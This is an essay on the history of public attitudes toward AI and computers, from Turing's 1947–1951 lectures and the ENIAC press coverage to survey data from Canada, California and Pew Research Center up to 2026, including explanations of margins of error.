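# Public attitudes toward AI risk: admiration for intelligent machines and awareness of what they mean for ordinary people

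## Turing's hopes for thinking machines and the question they raise about the public

Public attitudes toward AI risk are how people outside the field think and feel about the harm artificial intelligence (AI) might do to their jobs, their standing, their safety or humanity as a whole. Researchers study these attitudes mainly with surveys and experiments, and sometimes by observing whether people use AI products, join protests or change their vote. The subject predates AI software, as newspapers were running stories about "electronic brains" in 1946, when the world had only a handful of computers.

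The British mathematician Alan Turing (1912–1954) designed an early computer, and between 1947 and 1951 he told several audiences that computers would probably come to think, and eventually think better than people. He looked forward to this. A common suspicion is that the public has picked up his enthusiasm but not his foresight, and admires clever machines without noticing what they would mean for people who live by ordinary work. Either part of that suspicion could be wrong. Turing himself was less cheerful than it assumes, and he didn't expect the complaints to come from ordinary workers.

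### Masters and servants

On 20 February 1947 Turing spoke to the London Mathematical Society about the Automatic Computing Engine, the computer he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. *The Essential Turing* (Copeland, 2004) calls this the earliest known public lecture to mention computer intelligence. In *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947* (Turing, 1947), he divided the people who would work with the machine into "masters", who would write its programs, and "servants", who would feed it punched cards and fetch its data. He expected the machine to take over from both. Some of the servants' work would go to simple devices, such as one that reads values off a graph, a job young women did by eye at the time. The masters would keep their work longer, until their techniques became routine and somebody could write instructions for the computer to carry them out alone.

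Turing thought the masters, who programmed the computer, might refuse to write instructions that would let it replace them. They would "surround the whole of their work with mystery", he said, and fall back on "well chosen gibberish" whenever anyone made a dangerous suggestion. He called this "a very real danger". He was answering colleagues such as the physicist Douglas Hartree, who had tried to reassure the public that computers would automate labour but not thought. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (Gonçalves, 2024), Turing replied that masters were as liable to lose their places as servants. Gonçalves adds that Turing was the only computer pioneer to foresee what was about to happen to the human computers, most of them women, who did arithmetic for a living.

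A year later, in a report for the same laboratory, Turing listed the objections he kept hearing. The first was an unwillingness to admit that mankind could have any rivals in intellectual power. He found this as much among intellectuals as among other people, and remarked that intellectuals "have more to lose".

### Jefferson and the sonnet

The best-known opponent was Geoffrey Jefferson, professor of neurosurgery at Manchester, where Turing had moved in 1948. In a lecture to the Royal College of Surgeons on 9 June 1949, Jefferson said he would not accept that a machine equals a brain until it could write a sonnet or compose a concerto out of thoughts and emotions it had felt, and know that it had done so. He also feared that the idea of thinking machines would serve political dogmas hostile to human happiness and weaken the religious beliefs that supported good conduct.

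*The Times* reported the lecture and rang Manchester for a reply. Turing told the paper that he saw no reason why a machine should not enter any field of the human intellect and "eventually compete on equal terms". He called the comparison over sonnets a little unfair, since a machine's sonnet would be better appreciated by another machine. A Benedictine monk wrote to ask how far the country's rulers shared Turing's opinions. The *British Medical Journal* supposed that he had not meant the remark "to be taken too seriously". Historians still disagree about how seriously he meant it, and the journal's comment is the earliest printed version of that dispute.

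Turing published his considered answer to Jefferson in October 1950, in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*. He wrote that if the only proof of thought is to be the thinker and feel the thinking, then nobody can know that anyone else thinks either, and we get by on "the polite convention that everyone thinks". The two men debated the question with the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite in *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?*, which the BBC broadcast on 14 and 23 January 1952, but Jefferson did not change his mind.

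### A forecast about opinion

The 1950 paper is famous for the imitation game, now usually called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a hidden machine and a hidden person and has to say which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years a computer would play so well that an average interrogator would have at most a 70 per cent chance of being right after five minutes, compared with 50 per cent by guessing.

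Turing also predicted that by the end of the century, usage and "general educated opinion" would have changed so much that one could speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". On the first page of the same paper, he rejects as absurd the idea of settling whether machines can think by "a statistical survey such as a Gallup poll". He was right that a poll cannot tell us what a machine is doing, but a poll can check his forecast about what people would say.

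Gonçalves (2025), in *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy*, argues that Turing chose ordinary interrogators on purpose, so that a machine's success would mark a change in how the public saw machines. On this account, experts' judgments would be a poor measure of that change, because someone who can explain how a device works is less inclined to call it intelligent. Turing made a similar point in 1948, writing that our readiness to see intelligence in a thing depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself.

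The 1950 paper discusses an objection Turing named "heads in the sand", which holds that the consequences of machines thinking would be too dreadful, so we should hope that they cannot. Turing admitted that people seldom put it so openly, but he thought it "affects most of us who think about it at all". He wrote that people like to believe that man is superior to the rest of creation, and would most like to show that he is necessarily superior, because then he could not lose "his commanding position". Turing again expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectuals, who value thinking more than others do. He did not bother to refute the objection, saying that consolation would be more appropriate, and suggested looking for it in the transmigration of souls.

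Turing thought his contemporaries saw the consequences of thinking machines, disliked them, and so talked themselves out of believing in the machines. This is the opposite of the modern suspicion that people admire the machines and overlook the consequences.

### The two talks of 1951

On 15 May 1951 the BBC's Third Programme, its network for serious talks and music, broadcast Turing's talk *Can Digital Computers Think?*. He wrote it for people with no training. A 2018 post on the mathematics blog The Aperiodical described the script as clear and surprisingly current, apart from a long analogy about a desert island.

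Turing began with the man in the street, who hears "amazing accounts" of what computers do, most of them feats he could not manage himself, and either concludes that the machine must be a sort of brain or refuses to believe the accounts. Most scientists, Turing said, were contemptuous of this "almost superstitious attitude" because they knew that a computer only does what somebody has ordered it to do. Turing's own view was closer to that of the man in the street. A digital computer with enough storage and the right program can imitate any other calculating machine, so if a brain is a machine of that general sort, a computer could imitate a brain. Nobody yet knew how to write the program, but he was inclined to believe that somebody would.

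After the arguments he turned to what he called the irrational ones. Many people were extremely opposed to a thinking machine "simply because they do not like the idea", and he could see why:

- A machine that thinks might think more intelligently than we do, "and then where should we be?"
- Even if people kept the upper hand, say by switching off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled".
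- Pigs or rats might in principle supersede us too, but we have lived beside them so long that we no longer worry. The machines are much closer, and if the thing happens at all it will almost certainly be within a thousand years.

Turing called the prospect "remote but not astronomically remote" and "certainly something which can give us anxiety". Speakers on the subject usually ended by reassuring their audience that there was some human trait no machine could ever copy, but he declined to do so. He ended by saying that he wanted the machine himself because trying to build it would help us find out how we think.

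Turing gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), on the BBC discussion programme The '51 Society. He asked listeners to assume that thinking machines were possible and to consider the consequences. He expected great opposition from "intellectuals who were afraid of being put out of a job", but thought they would probably be mistaken, since they would have to work hard to keep their own intelligence up to the machines' standard. Once machine thinking had started, it "would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could grow cleverer by talking to each other. Turing concluded that people must expect the machines "to take control" sooner or later, as in Samuel Butler's *Erewhon*.

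Butler's 1872 novel grew out of a letter he had sent to a New Zealand newspaper nine years earlier, in which he playfully applied Darwin's ideas to machines. As Taylor and Dorin (2018) recount in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, Butler wrote in the letter that we are "creating our own successors" and that humans will become to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man. The machines would treat people quite kindly as long as they needed people to feed and mend them. Butler was gloomier by the time of the novel, in which the machines live on people as parasites.

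Turing foresaw both displacement and loss of control, and he said so on the radio. But the servants he described in 1947, the card-punchers and curve-readers, do not appear in his 1951 talks. Neither talk mentions wages, who would own the machines, or what anyone should do when they take over.

### Joke, mockery or satire

It is unclear how much of this Turing meant. Jack Copeland, who edited Turing's papers, described the vision of machines taking control as now-hackneyed "comic-strip stuff". The philosopher Diane Proudfoot reads Turing as gently mocking people who panic about machines, but with a serious edge, because he seemed to her almost to welcome the humiliation.

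Oxford University Press's *Alan Turing and evil Artificial Intelligence* (2018), an essay on the publisher's blog, makes the fullest case that Turing's remarks were mockery. It argues that he made fun of utopians and doomsayers alike and was a voice of sanity amid 1940s hysteria. Some of its evidence is good. The remark about sonnets is plainly a joke, and in 1952 Turing said a computer would not pass his test for at least a hundred years, which suggests he was not raising an alarm. Two other points are weaker. The essay takes the mention of *Erewhon* as Turing's signal that the passage about pigs and rats was ironic, but the two come from different talks. It also reports that he called the danger "remote" but omits the rest of his sentence, where he added that it was not astronomically remote and could give us anxiety.

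Bernardo Gonçalves, the historian of the Turing test quoted above, reads the jokes as satire. In his view, Turing was a utopian who was mocking people in authority who owed their position to a supposed monopoly on thinking, not the human race in general. On this reading, machines would mechanise their work, as earlier machines had mechanised weaving, which would make them ordinary people and spread power more widely. Gonçalves even places Turing not far from the idea that the wealth from intelligent machines should be nationalised or socialised.

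The satirical reading fits the texts better than the other two, at least in identifying intellectuals as the target. Turing mentioned intellectuals with something to lose in 1947, 1948, 1950 and 1951, too often for a passing quip. A college friend recalled that with Turing "jest and earnestness were often closely intermingled", so he could have been teasing his colleagues with a prediction he believed. The inference from this satire to shared wealth is much weaker. Turing said that masters should not be spared what servants would suffer, and Gonçalves extends this idea of equal exposure to loss into one of sharing the gains.

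The gap matters because critics now blame Turing for the treatment of workers. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has described a "Turing trap" in which machines that imitate people replace them, and workers lose their bargaining power to whoever controls the technology. Gonçalves replies that the blame belongs to an economic order that concentrates the proceeds, and asks why people contest the automation of white-collar work when they so often accept it for blue-collar work. That is a fair question, and it was Turing's too, but it leaves open how a warehouse worker replaced by a machine would make a living.

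### Wiener and the average worker

Turing's contemporary Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), had put that problem first. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm and that the coming one would devalue the human brain, at least for simple and routine decisions. Skilled scientists and administrators might keep their value, but people of average ability or below would have nothing to sell that anyone would pay for. In *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), he compared the automatic machine to slave labour because people who compete with it must accept the terms of slaves. He expected unemployment far worse than that of the 1930s.

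Turing and Wiener roughly agreed about the machines but disagreed about whom to worry about. Turing focused on the masters, who he thought were too good at protecting their own interests, while Wiener focused on people with only average skills to offer, who make up most of any electorate or survey sample. A member of the public who shared Turing's excitement but had never thought of Wiener's point would fit the modern suspicion.

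### Four questions that evidence can answer

Whether many such people exist is an empirical matter, and it comes apart into four questions.

1. Do people admire AI? Admiration here means a favourable response to what machines can do: excitement, awe, an expectation of benefit, or willingness to use them.
2. Do they expect it to harm society?
3. Do they expect it to harm them? More people may foresee damage to the country than to their own job or household. The difference between the two shares is the society-self gap: if 60 per cent expect harm to society and 25 per cent expect harm to themselves, the gap is 35 points.
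4. Do they give it priority? Salience is how readily an issue comes to mind and how high it ranks against others. Someone may tell an interviewer that AI worries her a great deal and never once raise it unprompted.

From here on, "awareness of consequences" covers the last three together. It means expecting effects on people's work, income, standing or safety, and thinking those effects matter.

A person can admire intelligent machines and fear them at the same time, as Turing more or less did, so strong admiration alone doesn't show that people overlook what the machines mean for ordinary people. For that suspicion to hold, admirers would have to expect little harm, or expect it and give it no weight. If most people instead foresee harm to society but not to themselves, they have noticed the consequences but expect to escape them, and they may or may not be right. If they foresee both kinds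 of harm and still rank AI below food prices as a concern, the explanation may simply be that food is currently expensive.

### How surveys answer them

Most of the evidence comes from surveys, which choose their respondents in different ways. In a probability sample, the pollster draws respondents at random from the population, for example from a list of all postal addresses, so that everybody has a known chance of selection. Many cheaper polls use volunteers from internet panels and match them to the population by characteristics such as age, sex and education. The matching can work well, but it cannot correct for a difference the pollster has not measured. People who sign up to answer questions on a website may well be more at ease with computers than people who do not, which could bias the results of a poll about AI.

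The margin of error is the range within which a survey percentage would usually fall through chance in sampling alone. For a simple random sample of n people, of whom a proportion p give some answer, the usual 95 per cent margin is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With 1,000 respondents and an answer near 50 per cent, the margin of error is 3 percentage points either way. With 5,000 respondents, it is about 1.4. Comparing two separate surveys combines the chance error of both, so a difference between two polls of 1,000 people must exceed about 4.4 points before chance becomes a poor explanation. Weighting the answers to fit the population usually widens these margins somewhat. Pollsters often quote a margin for volunteer panels too, but to do so they have to assume that the volunteers behave like a random sample.

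A poll's margin of error doesn't account for the effects of question wording. The same person may respond differently to "Are you worried about AI?" and "Are you more worried or more excited about AI?", and people who have never considered the matter will generally pick an answer anyway. Comparisons over time are safest when pollsters ask the same question in the same way of the same kind of sample.

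A survey experiment uses respondents' sensitivity to wording to measure how information affects their answers. The researcher randomly splits respondents into groups and varies what each group reads. For example, one group might read a forecast of job losses from AI while another reads nothing. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so the researcher can attribute a difference in their later answers to the text, within a margin of error. With 500 people in each group, that margin is about 6 points for a difference between two percentages near 50. Respondents usually answer within minutes of reading, so this kind of experiment can show that information changes people's answers, but not that the change lasts a month.

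## Press reports and surveys from 1946 to 2016

The American researcher Robert Lee ran a national survey about computers in 1963. For earlier years, newspapers are the best evidence of what the public thought. They are a poor measure of opinion, but they show what people with no other source were told about computers.

### Electronic brains

On 14 February 1946 the US Army and the University of Pennsylvania invited reporters to see ENIAC, a 30-ton electronic computer designed to calculate the paths of artillery shells. The mathematician Arthur Burks pushed a button and the machine added 5,000 numbers in one second. It then took 20 seconds to calculate the path of a shell that would have spent 30 seconds in the air. The same calculation took a person with a desk calculator three days.

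In *ENIAC*, Martin (1995) examined 43 newspaper articles and 5 journal articles from 1946 and 1947, focusing on their headlines. The recurring nouns for the machine were brain, robot, human, calculator and computer, and its usual attributes were fast, intelligent, infallible and conscious. The *Philadelphia Inquirer* called ENIAC a "Wonder Brain", the *New York World-Telegram* a "Magic Brain" and the *Boston Herald* a "Mechanical 'Einstein'", though the *New York Post* conceded that it wouldn't look after the baby yet.

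The *Philadelphia Record* announced that the machine "Does Work of 20,000 Persons", and meant it as praise. None of the headlines Martin prints mentions anyone losing work, although the army had trained about 100 people, mostly women with college degrees, to do these calculations by hand. These headlines fit the modern suspicion that the press of 1946 admired the machine without thinking about the people whose work it was doing.

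Scientists objected to the word "brain" almost at once. Douglas Hartree, the physicist whose reassurances Turing would answer in 1947, had tested ENIAC and described it soberly in *Nature* in October 1946. On 1 November *The Times* ran an article about it headed "An Electronic Brain". The following week the paper printed Hartree's letter of complaint under the heading "A Misleading Term; No Substitute for Thought". Even so, a British government press release that same month called Turing's Automatic Computing Engine "a New Automatic Brain". American newspapers took up the theme, and one reported that the British brain would make the American one look like a moron.

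John Mauchly, one of ENIAC's inventors, also played down what the machine could mean for people. He told the *Baltimore Sun* that it would free scientists from drudgery and would not replace original thought. When a high-school student wrote to him about doing algebra on a computer, he replied that bigger and faster machines made it more necessary for the country to train people in mathematics. An American article from November 1946 even reported that Turing rejected the idea that a machine could fully substitute for the human brain, and that he warned that the fashion for decrying human reason led "straight to Nazism". These views sound much more like Hartree's than like those Turing expressed in a London lecture three months later, and the newspaper may have confused the two men.

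Some of these corrections appeared in the same articles as the excited headlines. The *New York Journal-American* said that the country still needed minds like Einstein's, but only after a headline about a "Robot Brain". Martin reasonably chose to study headlines because many people read nothing else, but this means that her study records the most sensational line of each article. She gives examples of each image but does not count how often each appears. Her clippings come from the files of a patent lawsuit over the computer, held among the papers of Mauchly and another inventor, so they are articles that somebody with an interest in the machine had kept.

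Martin goes further and argues that these headlines shaped public attitudes for decades. Her evidence is that surveys from 1963 onwards found many people agreeing with the same images, but people could have picked those images up from films, cartoons or scientists. *Imagining the thinking machine*, an analysis of about 200 articles that *Scientific American* and *New Scientist* published between 1950 and 1975, disputes Martin's earlier account of journalists exaggerating and scientists correcting them, because researchers also promoted the idea of thinking machines. The mathematician John Kemeny told readers that there was no conclusive evidence of an essential gap between man and machine. Those magazines had expert readers, though, so they are better evidence of what engineers were hearing than of what the public was hearing.

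### The industry's reassurances

By the 1950s companies were buying computers for office work, and people had begun to ask what would happen to the staff. According to Penn State's *Attack of the Giant Brains*, the historian Charles Yood found boxes of cartoons, magazine articles and press releases from that period in IBM's archives. In one cartoon a furious manager tells an employee to stop thinking because the company has an electronic brain for that. In the 1957 film *Desk Set*, a television network installs a computer to help its research department, and the computer fires the whole department, the head of the network and the engineer who installed it.

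Yood thinks the fear came from many small things. Before buying a computer, a company usually sent in engineers to look for work it could automate, and clerks had to explain the dullest parts of their jobs to them. Managers promised not to fire anyone, but the clerks did not believe them. The computer industry responded with a public relations campaign, including testimony before Congress, to persuade Americans that the electronic brain did not destroy jobs. The campaign was awkward because consultants had been telling executives that the machines could do many business tasks better than people.

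A 1961 government study of 20 companies found that only nine of the 2,800 employees affected by the installation of a large computer were laid off. That number makes the fears look exaggerated, but Yood considers it misleading. Some companies moved people to other departments and waited for women to leave when they married or became pregnant. Jobs could disappear this way without layoffs, and young women who applied later would not have found a vacancy.

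An industry has little reason to campaign against a fear nobody has, so the campaign is decent evidence that some white-collar workers understood within ten years of the ENIAC headlines that computers could affect them, though it doesn't show how many did.

### Lee's two dimensions

Lee's survey, published in 1970 as *Social Attitudes and the Computer Revolution*, was the first of these sources to ask the public directly. He found that Americans' beliefs about computers fell along two dimensions: the computer as a useful tool that serves human purposes, and the computer as an autonomous thinking machine. The second was associated with awe and a sense of human inferiority.

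A dimension here is a group of statements that people tend to accept or reject together. Martin quotes several from the second dimension: that computers can think as a human being does, that they make you feel machines can be smarter than people, that there is no limit to what they can do, that they "stagger your imagination", and that they are "kind of strange and frightening".

Lee's most useful finding is that the two dimensions were independent. People who thought computers were useful were about as likely as other people to see them as uncanny thinking machines. If half the public held each view, independence would mean that a quarter held both, a quarter held neither, and half held just one, whereas nobody would hold both if the views were mutually exclusive.

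Later writers have sometimes missed this point. The summary of an Australian study, discussed below, describes Lee as finding that people regarded computers as "either" beneficial tools "or" awesome thinking machines, which wrongly suggests that the public was split into two camps. The distinction also matters for survey design, because a single scale from favourable to unfavourable puts a person with strong hopes and strong fears in the middle, next to someone who has never thought about computers.

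Lee's result also complicates the idea of admiration. In 1963, people who were awed by the computer tended to be uneasy about it, and they did not necessarily expect much good from it.

### Canadian hopes and fears in 1971

The fullest survey of the period is Canadian. Social Survey Research Centre's *The Public Looks at Computer Services* (1972) reports on 1,030 interviews held in people's homes in June 1971. The survey used a modified probability sample of heads of household and had a margin of error of 3.1 percentage points. Interviewers read out statements about computers and asked whether people agreed or disagreed.

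| Statement | Agree (%) | Disagree (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Computers are important in scientific research | 86 | 6 |
| Computers will give us more leisure time | 73 | 18 |
| Computers will cause unemployment | 71 | 24 |
| Computers make you think individuals are just becoming numbers | 62 | 29 |
| Computers will mean a higher standard of living | 47 | 35 |
| People are going too far in using computers | 43 | 38 |
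| Computers can think the way humans can | 14 | 77 |

The survey's summary gives the unemployment figure as 70 per cent and combines it with a separate statement about computers making serious errors, which nearly as many people agreed with. Respondents actually heard the blunt statement in the table, which didn't specify how much unemployment there would be, when, or who would lose their jobs. Every statement also invited agreement, and some people will agree with almost anything an interviewer reads to them, which probably inflates both the hopeful and the fearful figures.

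Still, many of the Canadians surveyed must have been both hopeful and fearful. If 86 per cent agreed about scientific research and 71 per cent about unemployment, at least 57 per cent must have agreed with both. Similarly, at least 44 per cent must have expected both more leisure and more unemployment. Some of them may have regarded the two as the same thing. In the group discussions before the survey, people in Montreal connected extra leisure with enforced idleness, and several participants doubted that people would know what to do with the time.

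Turing had expected the loudest complaints from people paid to think. In Canada, the Social Survey Research Centre found the reverse: 74 per cent of blue-collar workers thought computers would cause unemployment, compared with 60 per cent of professional and managerial respondents. Chance would seldom produce a difference of more than about 8 points between groups of that size. The people Wiener had worried about seem to have recognized the risk without his warnings. Women were more worried than men, by 78 per cent to 62.

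People expected computers to change society more than their own lives long before anyone polled them about AI. Asked how much computers would change things, 36 per cent expected a great or complete change in society and 50 per cent expected one in the lives of today's children, but only 11 per cent expected one in their own lives. The 25-point gap between society and self covers both good and bad change, so it is not quite the society-self gap for harm.

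Like Lee, the researchers also looked for statements that went together. Fear of unemployment grouped with fears of depersonalisation and losing control, while the benefits to science and education formed a separate group. This looks like Lee's result, except that belief in the computer as a "supermachine", which can make better decisions than people and has almost no limits, formed a third group. Canadians could apparently be impressed by the computer without being frightened of it. The researchers warned that the pattern was weak, since all seven groups together accounted for only 53 per cent of the variation in people's answers.

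Computers in 1971 were also very different from what people now call AI. Only 13 per cent of the sample said they had any direct contact with one, and far more knew computers as the machines that printed their bills. When asked what a computer was, 60 per cent chose "a very efficient mathematical machine", 19 per cent "just another appliance" and 16 per cent "an intelligent machine". Those who foresaw unemployment may have been picturing a payroll department with fewer clerks, and most were not imagining a machine that could rival the human mind.

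### Californians weigh benefits against drawbacks

People can foresee a bad effect and still give it little weight. In *They Watch and Wonder*, La Porte and Metlay (1973) came closer than the Canadian researchers to measuring how people weigh such effects. They commissioned interviews with a random sample of 980 California adults in the summer of 1972, and asked whether various technologies had made life better or worse. Opinion of automated factories was favourable on balance, with 64 per cent saying better and 19 per cent worse, though household appliances were more popular, at 93 and 3.5 per cent.

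Poorer people were more likely to say that technology had made life worse. For five familiar technologies taken together, nearly 30 per cent of those with incomes under $3,000 said so, compared with 13 per cent of those with incomes over $20,000.

La Porte and Metlay then described twelve technologies still to come or still spreading. Data banks, their term for large computer files on the characteristics and behaviour of the public, drew the most opposition, more than altering people's inherited genes. People expected each of the twelve to affect others' lives more than their own. This casts some doubt on any explanation of the society-self gap that depends on computers in particular, since the Californians surveyed in 1972 also showed the gap for monorails.

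The study gives mixed evidence on whether admiration crowds out concern. When people were fairly certain that a technology would bring benefits, their opinion of its drawbacks made little further difference to whether they supported it. Drawbacks mattered a good deal to people who were unsure of the benefits. This is close to the modern suspicion, except that the enthusiasts had not overlooked the drawbacks. They had been asked about them a moment before and supported the technology anyway. On data banks, however, certainty about drawbacks mattered about as much to support as certainty about benefits across the whole sample.

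The second finding comes from a question about what should decide whether to develop a new technology. The Californians surveyed ranked seven considerations, and the effect on employment came first on average, just ahead of pollution. Leisure time, the best-known promise of automation, came last, below even the image of the United States abroad. Because the interviewer raised the subject of jobs, the ranking doesn't show whether respondents would have brought it up themselves.

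### Computers in later polls

The next surveys are less detailed, or known mainly through other people's accounts. In 1971 the American Federation of Information Processing Societies (AFIPS) ran a national survey with *Time* magazine. Martin lists it among the surveys that still found a significant number of people who thought of computers as awesome thinking machines. Ahl (1976) used it as a baseline in *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* and concluded that by 1975 people had become more optimistic about most uses of computers. The exception was credit records, where approval had fallen from 75 to 64 per cent.

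Neither trend is reliable. Ahl's own figures come from 843 people in the United States and Germany who answered a survey by *Creative Computing*, a magazine for computer enthusiasts. About a third had training or experience in computing at a time when few people had either. More than a third were students or aged 20 and under. Volunteers like these would probably give more positive answers than a national sample, even if national opinion had not changed.

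The survey is more useful for comparing its own respondents with one another. About 85 per cent agreed that computers would improve education, while 79 per cent of adults but only 54 per cent of young people expected them to improve health care. The magazine also offered two statements about work that were milder than the Canadian one. The first was that computers would create as many jobs as they eliminate, and the second was that they would replace low-skill jobs and create jobs needing special training. Adults generally accepted both, according to Creative Computing (1976). Young people, who could imagine computers doing much more than repetitive tasks, were more doubtful. In this small and odd sample, the people who thought computers could do the most were not the most relaxed about them.

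Meanwhile, privacy had become as common a worry as jobs. The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* (1980) summarised a national survey by Louis Harris, paid for by an insurance company. Sixty per cent of Americans said computers had improved the quality of life, slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy, and 80 per cent said computers made it easier to get hold of confidential information improperly. At least 40 per cent must therefore have believed both that computers had improved life and that they made this kind of misuse easier. Canadians showed the same mixture of approval and fear, though the fear was a different one. The article doesn't give the sample size or the full wording, so small differences between these figures deserve little weight.

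Morrison (1983), in *A survey of attitudes toward computers*, followed up Lee's work with a survey in Australia. Australians expressed much concern that computers would put people out of work and dehumanise them, and were uneasy about how far the machines could control their lives. Morrison suggested that attitudes might have changed in the decade since Lee published. But Lee had interviewed Americans, nearly twenty years earlier, so the difference could as easily be between the two countries.

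Martin also cites a 1991 study in which a significant number of people still saw computers as awesome thinking machines. Many of the respondents had probably used a computer at work by then, so familiarity had evidently not dispelled the idea.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Like Martin, the computer scientists Ethan Fast and Eric Horvitz studied newspapers, but they had better tools and focused on AI instead of computers in general. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), they searched *New York Times* articles from 1986 to 2016 for paragraphs about AI, then paid online workers to judge how optimistic or pessimistic each paragraph was and which hopes and worries it contained. Their evidence is more systematic than a set of clippings that happened to survive, and it covers the text as well as the headlines.

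The newspaper's discussion of AI rose sharply after 2009, and throughout the thirty years it was more often optimistic than pessimistic. Particular worries grew in the later years, including worries about losing control of AI, its ethics and its effect on work. Hopes for AI in health care and education also grew. The overall balance of tone stayed positive, so it does not show the increase in articles about lost jobs.

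Despite its title, the study covers what one newspaper printed for readers who were better educated than most Americans. The Canadian interviews show that the same people held both hopes and fears. The rise of both in the *Times* doesn't show this, because a cheerful paragraph about medical diagnosis and a gloomy one about lorry drivers can come from different reporters and reach different readers. The study does show that by 2016 attentive *Times* readers had ample opportunity to learn that AI might threaten people's work, whereas readers of the ENIAC headlines in 1946 learned only how many people's work the machine could do.

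## Repeated surveys of Americans since 2018

Measuring whether public opinion about AI changed requires repeated surveys, since newspapers can show only what readers could have learned about it. Few American pollsters repeated their questions about AI before the 2020s.

Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, reviewed the research and knew of no long-running survey that tracked American attitudes. The one-off studies were also often weak. Of 112 in their database, 18 per cent used a probability sample, and 43 per cent recruited people online without quotas or other correction. A few single questions go back further. Dreksler, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance*, cite one on whether machines able to think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy. In January 2023, 73 per cent of Americans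 thought so, about the same as in April 2015.

### The starting point in 2018

The political scientists Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 American adults in June 2018 through YouGov, a polling company that matches volunteers to the population. They told each person that AI means computer systems doing tasks that usually need human intelligence, gave five examples from a list that included translation and diagnosing disease, and asked how much the person supported or opposed developing AI. According to the Center for the Governance of AI's *General attitudes toward AI*, 41 per cent supported it, 22 per cent opposed it, 28 per cent did neither and 10 per cent didn't know.

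Support was lower among people with less money and education. Among those with household incomes under $30,000, 33 per cent supported developing AI, compared with 59 per cent of those with over $100,000. Among people with a high-school education or less, 29 per cent supported it, compared with 57 per cent of college graduates. Zhang and Dafoe suggest that people whose jobs are easier to automate may be less keen on the technology. They did not test this, but the pattern counts somewhat against the idea that ordinary workers admire intelligent machines without noticing what the machines might do to them. Young adults were also more supportive than older people, and Democrats more than Republicans, but in later surveys both differences disappeared or reversed.

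In 2018, survey respondents who rated 15 global risks placed harm from AI among the less likely and less damaging ones over the next ten years. Most people knew that driverless cars and voice assistants used AI, but most assumed that Google Search and Netflix recommendations did not.

### Concern and excitement

The best series of American surveys comes from Pew Research Center, a polling organisation that recruits its panel from randomly chosen home addresses. Pew asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Pew Research Center (2026) lists the answers from six rounds of the survey.

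| Survey dates | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| 12–18 December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
| 31 July–6 August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| 12–18 August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| 9–15 June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| 22–28 June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

Concern jumped once, between December 2022 and August 2023, and has barely changed since. Most of the increase came from the middle answer, which fell 10 points, while "more excited" fell 5.

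The margins of error show which of these changes deserve attention. Pew Research Center's *The American Trends Panel survey methodology* (2026) gives a margin of 1.8 points for the latest survey, which had 3,488 respondents. The 2025 survey had 5,023, and for another survey of about that size Pew Research Center gives 1.6. The margin for the difference between two surveys is the square root of the sum of the two squared margins:

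√(1.6² + 1.8²) ≈ 2.4 points.

Suppose each survey had a margin of error of 2 points, which is probably too pessimistic. The margin for the difference between two surveys is then √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points. The rise from 38 to 52 per cent is 14 points, five times that margin, and chance cannot produce a difference that large in any realistic number of surveys. The rise from 50 to 52 per cent is smaller than the margin, so it may be chance.

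Changes in method don't explain the jump either. In 2021 Pew asked about "artificial intelligence computer programs", which it shortened to "artificial intelligence" in 2022. That might account for some of the early fall in excitement, from 18 to 15 per cent. Everyone answered online until the middle of 2024, when some panel members began answering by telephone. Both changes fall outside the eight months in which concern rose. Few people agree to join such panels and stay in them, and Pew's response rate, counting refusals at every stage, is 3 per cent. If the people who stay are unusual, every figure in the table could be off by several points, but this would create a jump only if they had suddenly become more unusual.

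In 2026, only 9 per cent of Americans answered "more excited than concerned", the answer to expect from someone who admires AI and overlooks the harm. The middle answer is harder to interpret because it would suit both Turing and someone with no feelings about AI.

Expressing concern also doesn't show that someone is aware of what AI means for ordinary people, because the question doesn't specify what there is to be concerned about. In 2021 Pew Research Center asked people to explain their answers in their own words. Pew's *How Americans think about artificial intelligence* reports that 19 per cent of the mainly concerned gave lost jobs as their main reason, 16 per cent gave privacy, surveillance or hacking, and 12 per cent gave the loss of human connection and qualities. The mainly concerned were 37 per cent of the public, so about 7 per cent of all adults were mainly concerned and brought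 up jobs without prompting. Many more would have agreed that jobs were at risk if Pew had suggested it.

Americans who were mainly excited about AI in 2021 gave practical reasons. Almost a third thought it would make life and society better, and 13 per cent expected it to save time. Only 6 per cent, equal to about 1 per cent of the public, said that AI was interesting or exciting in itself. Awe at a thinking machine, one of Lee's two dimensions, was apparently not why most of them were excited.

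### Young adults change their minds

The national figure has been flat since 2023, but the share has risen a lot in some age groups and fallen a lot in others. These are the shares of each age group who were more concerned than excited, from Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026).

| Year | Ages 18–29 (%) | Ages 30–49 (%) | Ages 50–64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
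| 2021 | 31 | 34 | 41 |
| 2022 | 29 | 34 | 43 |
| 2023 | 42 | 48 | 59 |
| 2024 | 39 | 47 | 56 |
| 2025 | 47 | 48 | 52 |
| 2026 | 55 | 51 | 47 |

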